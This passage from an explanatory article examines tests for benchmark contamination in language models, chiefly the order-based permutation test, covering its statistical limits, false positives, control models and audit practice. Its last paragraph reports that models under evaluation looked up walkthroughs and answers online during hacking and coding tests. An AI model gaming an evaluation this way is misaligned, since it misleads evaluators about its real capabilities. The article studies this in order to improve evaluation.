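Source documents can also help a model by teaching it some of a benchmark's material, but they don't show how the benchmark's creator ordered the questions. Oren and colleagues give the examples of Wikipedia, which SQuAD quotes, and the professional exams used in MMLU.

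*Gaperon* (2025), a report on a family of French and English models, gives two more cases. HellaSwag draws partly on the how-to site WikiHow, and LAMBADA comes from a collection of books. Early in training, the smallest Gaperon model scored well below comparable models on both benchmarks, and the researchers looked for an explanation in the other models' training sources. They consider it hard to separate real ability from the benefit of such indirect leakage, and recommend that developers evaluate models on material from different sources than they train on.

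For the same reason, the test misses many cases in which a model trained on the exact questions. In fine-tuning, developers commonly treat each question and answer as a separate example and shuffle the examples before training. The model then never sees one question followed by the next in the file, so the test is no more likely to flag it than a clean model, even if it memorizes every answer. Oren and colleagues do not discuss this case, but this limitation follows from how the test works.

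The test's reliance on example order also limits what auditors can learn by comparing versions of a model. *Contamination Report for Multilingual Benchmarks* (2024) applied the test to both base models and their instruction-tuned versions to find out at which stage contamination had occurred. The test is poorly suited to this because contamination during instruction tuning often leaves no trace of the order, so finding nothing new in the tuned version is weak evidence that the tuning data was clean.

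Long questions cause a milder form of the problem in pretraining. Developers typically join documents and cut them into windows of fixed length, and the model learns to predict each token only from the earlier tokens in its window. The models trained on planted test sets had windows of 2,048 tokens, enough for about 18 BoolQ questions. If a single question fills the window, there are no neighbouring questions in it, so the model can learn very little about their order.

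A further gap comes from the arithmetic of the sharded test. Suppose that only a small part of the file leaked, such as the first twenty questions in a tutorial, and that they all fall in one shard. Let that shard's difference be $D$ and, for simplicity, let the other differences be zero. With $r$ shards, the mean difference is $D/r$ and the standard deviation is $D/\sqrt{r}$, so

$$t = \frac{D/r}{(D/\sqrt{r})/\sqrt{r}} = 1$$

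The result is 1 however large $D$ is, because a single extreme value raises the standard deviation along with the mean. With 50 shards, this gives a p-value of about 0.16. If $k$ shards leaked and all have the same difference, then

$$t = \sqrt{\frac{k(r-1)}{r-k}}$$

and at least three of the 50 must have leaked for the p-value to fall below 0.05. Random variation in the clean shards changes these figures somewhat, but a stronger memory of the leaked part doesn't help. The exact alternative to the t-test, which ranks the total for the unshuffled shards among the shuffled totals, has no such ceiling. One large difference can put the unshuffled total above all the others.

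### Why "not significant" does not mean "clean"

Researchers sometimes use the test to certify that a model is clean. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (2025) compares ways of altering benchmarks to counter contamination. The comparison required uncontaminated pairs of a model and a benchmark. To select them, the researchers ran the sharded test and two other detectors on 14 models and four benchmarks, and treated a p-value below 0.05 on the sharded test as a sign of contamination. Using three detectors is more careful than using one, but some of the selected pairs may still have been contaminated, because Min-K% Prob, one of the other two detectors, also failed on the planted test sets with a single copy.

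A non-significant result is informative only if the test would probably have detected the contamination in question. Shihab and colleagues try to put a number on this for tests that score each question separately and average the scores. Let $e$ be the difference between the average scores of seen and unseen questions, measured in standard deviations of the unseen scores. If a model saw a share $\alpha$ of the benchmark, the average score shifts by $\alpha e$. The average of $m$ scores has a standard error of $1/\sqrt{m}$, so the shift amounts to $\alpha e \sqrt{m}$ standard errors. With a false positive rate of 5%, detecting it 80% of the time takes a shift of about 2.486 standard errors. The smallest share that the test can reliably detect is therefore

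$$\alpha_{\min} \approx \frac{2.486}{e\sqrt{m}}$$

With a weak signal of $e = 0.2$ and a benchmark of 1,000 questions, the smallest detectable share is about 39%. If a model had trained on a third of the benchmark, the test would miss it more than one time in five. With 100 questions the formula gives 124%, so the test would fall short of 80% power even if the entire benchmark had leaked. Halving the smallest detectable share takes four times as many questions.

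Shihab and colleagues then checked the formula and found it unreliable for small samples. In three comparisons where the formula estimated that 8 to 30 questions would give 80% power, the actual power was 67%, 56% and 62%. In nine later comparisons, power was below the target in all nine, ranging from 1% to 74%. They recommend simulating the test on questions known to be seen or unseen instead of relying on the formula.

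Other detectors also have trouble at this scale. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) applied three methods, none of them the order test, to 25 models and found that one lacked power on benchmark-sized data. Shihab and colleagues counted only 201 of the study's 335 audit outcomes as correct.

An auditor also needs to know the power of the order test, but the 39% figure does not apply to it because it compares whole shards and measures memory of a sequence. The auditor would have to estimate how large the differences between the canonical and shuffled orders would be if the model had seen the file a given number of times, and how much those differences would vary from shard to shard. Both depend on the model, its training data and the length of the questions. The planted models provide estimates for 1.4 billion parameters and 20.2 billion training tokens. For a commercial model,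 an outsider usually has no comparable version with known contamination on which to measure these quantities.

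## When is a positive result wrong, and how should evaluators use the test?

Oren and colleagues used BioMedLM as a negative control, a model known not to have trained on the benchmarks. BioMedLM is a language model trained only on PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, so the test should find no contamination in it. The test found none on the seven benchmarks in their main audit, where BioMedLM's lowest p-value was 0.236. But on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects, BioMedLM got a p-value of $10^{-38}$ on both the high-school European history and high-school world history files. GPT-2 XL, which is older than MMLU and so cannot have trained on it, got the same p-value on both.

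The paper prints $10^{-38}$ where the software returned a p-value of zero. Oren and colleagues used 1,000 shuffles per MMLU file, and none of their other MMLU p-values is below 0.001, so the zeros probably mean that no shuffle scored higher than the canonical order. The corrected formula would then give 1/1001, or about 0.001, which would still clearly flag both models as contaminated even though they were clean.

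### Why a clean model can prefer the published order

Oren and colleagues speculate that these files are not exchangeable, but they don't identify the cause. The most likely cause is that questions share passages. History exams often print a document and ask several questions about it, and a benchmark file has to repeat the document with each question.

Suppose two neighbouring questions share a 200-token passage. The first time, a model might give each token a log probability of −3, for a total of −600. When the passage repeats straight afterwards, the model can copy it, and the total might rise to −20. The European history file has 165 questions, so a random shuffle puts the two questions about 55 places apart on average. When the model reaches the second copy, the first is no longer in its context, and the file's log probability falls by 580. A clean model therefore assigns a higher log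 probability to the canonical order, because it can copy from the preceding question.

Weaker patterns have the same effect on a smaller scale. A question about the Ottoman Empire is easier to predict after another question about the Ottoman Empire, so a model also assigns a higher probability to the published order when a file is sorted by topic. The test's proof assumes that the model is independent of the benchmark and that the benchmark is exchangeable. A low p-value is evidence that at least one of these assumptions is false, but it doesn't show which.

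### The MMLU repair

To salvage part of MMLU, Oren and colleagues dropped the 14 files on which the test flagged either control model, BioMedLM or GPT-2 XL. They don't give the cut-off, but 0.05 fits the 43 files they kept. With two models and 57 files, chance alone would remove five or six files at that cut-off, so the filter probably discarded some good ones.

They then combined the 43 p-values for each model with Fisher's method, which computes

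$$X = -2\sum_{i=1}^{k} \ln p_i$$

and compares the result with a chi-squared distribution with $2k$ degrees of freedom. The method can turn many weak signals into a stronger one. Three p-values of 0.1, for example, combine to about 0.03. The combined p-values were 0.014 for LLaMA2-7B, 0.011 for Mistral-7B and 0.362 for Pythia-1.4B.

Oren and colleagues call the two low p-values only heuristic evidence. Fisher's method assumes that the p-values are independent, which they doubt, and the filter has no guarantee because it removes only the grouping that the control models could exploit. LLaMA2-7B and Mistral-7B are larger than either control and might respond to subtler patterns, while Pythia-1.4B, which is about the size of GPT-2 XL, showed no effect. Mild contamination of the two larger models would produce the same results. Meta's own study of LLaMA2 found mild MMLU contamination, which makes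 contamination a more plausible explanation for that model, but the order test can't confirm it.

### How control models can mislead

*Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks* reports a case in which the conclusion depended on the choice of control model. The test flagged LLaVA-OneVision, a model that takes images as well as text, on PathVQA, a set of questions about pathology images (p = 0.002). The researchers then tested BLIP-2, a general model from 2023 with no documented training on medical questions, and got p = 0.0016. They attributed both results to the way the PathVQA file groups questions by source slide. A second general model, InstructBLIP, got p = 1.000 on the same file. If the researchers had used only InstructBLIP as a control, they would have had no reason to doubt the LLaVA-OneVision result.

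The same audit flagged all five medical and general models it tested on a public copy of OmniMedVQA, another medical benchmark, with p-values from about 0.0001 to 0.0028. BLIP-2 got p = 1.000, which the researchers took as support for contamination in the other models. But a p-value of 1.000 from 10,000 shuffles means that nearly every shuffle scored at least as high as the canonical order. With an exchangeable file and a clean model, this happens about once in 2,000 tests. Ties could also produce it, but BLIP-2 got p = 0.31 when the researchers re-sorted the same questions, so the order does affect its scores. The published order therefore probably has some structure that lowers BLIP-2's score and might raise the scores of other models.

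The test flagged the same five models when the researchers sorted the questions by answer length, an order that nobody had published. The five models may still have trained on OmniMedVQA, but the test's guarantee doesn't cover these results.

The re-sorting that gave BLIP-2 a p-value of 0.31 ordered the questions by a hash, a scrambled code computed from each question's identifier. All the flags disappeared under this order. This is a useful check that the software doesn't flag arbitrary orders, but it can't show whether memorization or grouping caused the original flags, because sorting by hash breaks up the groups as well as the published sequence.

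### The multilingual audit

Grouping is a particular concern for the test's largest set of positive results. In *Contamination Report for Multilingual Benchmarks*, Ahuja, Gumma and Sitaram tested seven models on seven multilingual benchmarks and flagged 45 of the 49 model-benchmark pairs. They report no negative control, so we can't tell from the study how often the test would have flagged a clean model on these files.

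Their threshold was 1/(1+768), or 0.0013, because they used 768 shuffles. This is the lowest p-value the permutation test can produce with that many shuffles. Their rule requires a p-value below the threshold, so the permutation test could not give a positive result. The sharded test, which they ran with 48 shards, has no such minimum. The value is reasonable, since dividing 0.05 by 49 tests gives about 0.001. But the number of shuffles is a poor basis for a threshold, because an auditor with more computing time would automatically apply a stricter one.

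These benchmarks contain many related items. XQuAD is a translation of part of SQuAD, which has several questions about each Wikipedia paragraph. XNLI pairs each premise with several hypotheses, and FLORES includes sentences from the same article. If the files keep related items together, an uncontaminated model will tend to assign the published order a higher probability than a shuffled one.

Pooling the languages may have added another kind of grouping. Ahuja and colleagues took 5,000 items per benchmark, spread evenly over its languages, and do not state how they ordered the items. XNLI has 15 languages, which gives about 333 items per language and 104 per shard. If the items ran language by language, 12 of the 48 shards would contain a change of language. Shuffling the items within those shards would mix the two languages and make the text harder to predict. If the 12 shards all had the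 same positive difference and the others had none, the formula for partial leaks gives $t \approx 4.0$ and a p-value of about 0.0001, which is low enough to be flagged.

One comparison in the study suggests that grouping is not the whole explanation. An earlier audit with the same test did not flag XNLI or XStoryCloze, a story-completion benchmark, in any of three older models. If the grouping in those files were enough to produce a positive result, the earlier audit should have found one too. Ahuja and colleagues conclude that newer models are more likely to have trained on the benchmarks. They may be right, but newer models also make better use of context, and the two audits may have arranged the data differently. The results cannot distinguish contamination from grouping, and some or all of the 45 pairs may well be contaminated.

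### How to run an audit

An audit that avoids these problems starts with the benchmark's creator and needs several checks from the auditor:

1. The creator shuffles the file at random before first publishing it and says so in the documentation, as Oren and colleagues urge. A clean model then has no pattern in the published order to exploit. Reshuffling an old benchmark only helps with models that later train on the new file.
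2. If there is no record of a shuffle, the auditor looks for numbering, duplicates, shared passages and sorting by topic. Where questions come in sets, the auditor can shuffle whole sets and leave each one intact. This is valid if the order of the sets is itself arbitrary, though it leaves fewer items to shuffle and so reduces power.
3. The auditor fixes the file version, the number of shards and shuffles, the threshold and the list of models before seeing any results. Someone who tries five settings and reports the lowest p-value could raise a 5% false positive rate to as much as 23%. Oren and colleagues kept to 50 shards for this reason.
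4. The auditor runs several negative controls, including the most capable model that is reliably clean. Models released before the benchmark are the safest choice, but they are usually weaker than the model under audit. A p-value very close to 1 is also a warning that the order isn't random.
5. For a positive control, the auditor trains an open model further on ordinary text with a known number of copies of a similar, shuffled file, and runs the test on it with the same settings. This is only an approximation, since the model has less time to forget the file than it would in a full training run.
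6. The auditor corrects for the number of tests, and reports any negative result together with the smallest number of copies that the test detected in the positive control.

The controls need not take too much computing time. Ahuja and colleagues used eight H100 chips for 362 hours in their audit, or about 2,900 chip-hours. With 25 shuffles per shard, which is about as many as the test needs, the audit would have taken about 100 chip-hours.

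### Which models can be audited

Anyone with suitable hardware can audit an open-weight model, such as the Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen models in the audits above.

To test a closed model, an auditor needs an interface that returns the log probability of every token in a text the user supplies. Log probabilities for generated text are not enough. In principle, an auditor could submit the benchmark one token at a time and look up the real next token in the model's list of likely ones. But testing 1,000 questions of 50 tokens each, in the original order and 25 shuffled orders, would take 1.3 million requests, and unlikely tokens would be missing from the lists. Providers can change what they return, so an auditor needs to check the current documentation for the exact model. Developers can always run the test on their own models, and could give an outside evaluator the same access.

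### Other evidence of contamination

The most direct evidence of contamination comes from the training data. In *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) found usable information about overlap for only 9 of 30 models. Four had open training data, and the developers of the other five had published their own analysis or filtering. Zhang and colleagues see the order test and similar methods as a way to check developers' reports, not to replace them.

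Benchmark creators can also plant markers before they publish. *DyePack*, from 2025, adds questions with randomly chosen target answers and flags a model that reproduces them. With eight markers and ten possible answers for each, a clean model would match seven or more about 7.3 times in ten million, which is the false positive rate reported for the benchmark MMLU-Pro. Like the order test on a shuffled file, the method bases its guarantee on randomness that the creator introduced, but it needs only the model's answers, so it also works on closed models. It can't help with benchmarks that are already public.

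*ConStat* (2024) compares a model's performance on a benchmark with its performance on reference benchmarks. It reports very high contamination in Mistral-7B, for which the order test had found only one borderline result. The two methods measure different things, since *ConStat* defines contamination by its effect on performance, regardless of the order of the questions.

Score comparisons need clean controls too. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) compares scores on original and paraphrased questions. On HellaSwag, clean models scored about 21 points higher on the originals because paraphrasing had made the questions harder for every model. With a clean baseline's gap subtracted, the method flagged five of eight models that had trained on one copy of the test set and neither of two clean controls.

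A developer willing to cooperate can also correct the score. *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes inserting some test questions into the training data at known rates to learn how memorization shows up in that model. In simulations with heavy contamination of randomly chosen MMLU questions, the paper's best correction reduced the typical error from 13.1 percentage points to 1.8. When the leaked questions were the hard ones, the same correction reduced it only from 29.2 to 15.4.

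Some alternatives fail for much the same reason that the order test fails on grouped files. In *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert explain why the three detectors they tested were right in only 201 of 335 trials. One of them, LLM Dataset Inference, compares a suspect dataset with similar data that the model has not seen. It wrongly flagged OLMo 2, a model with public training data, for exposure to the training parts of MMLU and the reading benchmark DROP. Differences in difficulty or style between the training and test parts of these benchmarks probably caused the errors.

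A second detector generates its own comparison text, and with benchmark-sized data this text was too easy to distinguish from the real data. The third, CoDeC, checks whether seeing other examples from a dataset helps the model predict the next one, but it gave similar scores to the parts of a dataset that the model had trained on and the parts it hadn't. Zarzecki and colleagues conclude that statistical audits can complement a transparent record of the training data but can't yet replace it.

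### What laboratories and governments do

Anthropic's checks on its model Claude Mythos Preview vary by benchmark, according to *Benchmark Contamination*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). For SWE-bench, a Claude model compares each software fix with the official one and estimates the probability that the tested model had memorized it. A companion summary, *swe bench*, says the judge looks for copied code and distinctive comments, and discounts similarities that any competent programmer would produce. The order test would be little use here because the fixes are also available in the original projects. But the judge's estimates have no guaranteed false positive rate.

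Government guidance puts more weight on preventing contamination than on detecting it. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* in 2026. The guidance tells evaluators to consider contamination risk and suggests keeping questions or answers private, but does not recommend a detection method. It also treats preregistration, in which evaluators document and approve their experiments before they start work on the model, as best practice. The US standards agency NIST opened an evaluation programme in July 2026 that withholds its test data from developers, as reported in PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

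Answers can leak during an evaluation even when the test data is private. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched transcripts of hacking and coding evaluations and found models looking up walkthroughs and answers on the internet, which it calls "solution contamination". This can make a score overstate a dangerous capability even if the model never trained on the benchmark, and a test that checks for the benchmark in training data cannot detect it. Evaluators have to read the transcripts or, as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises, turn off internet access where the task doesn't need it.
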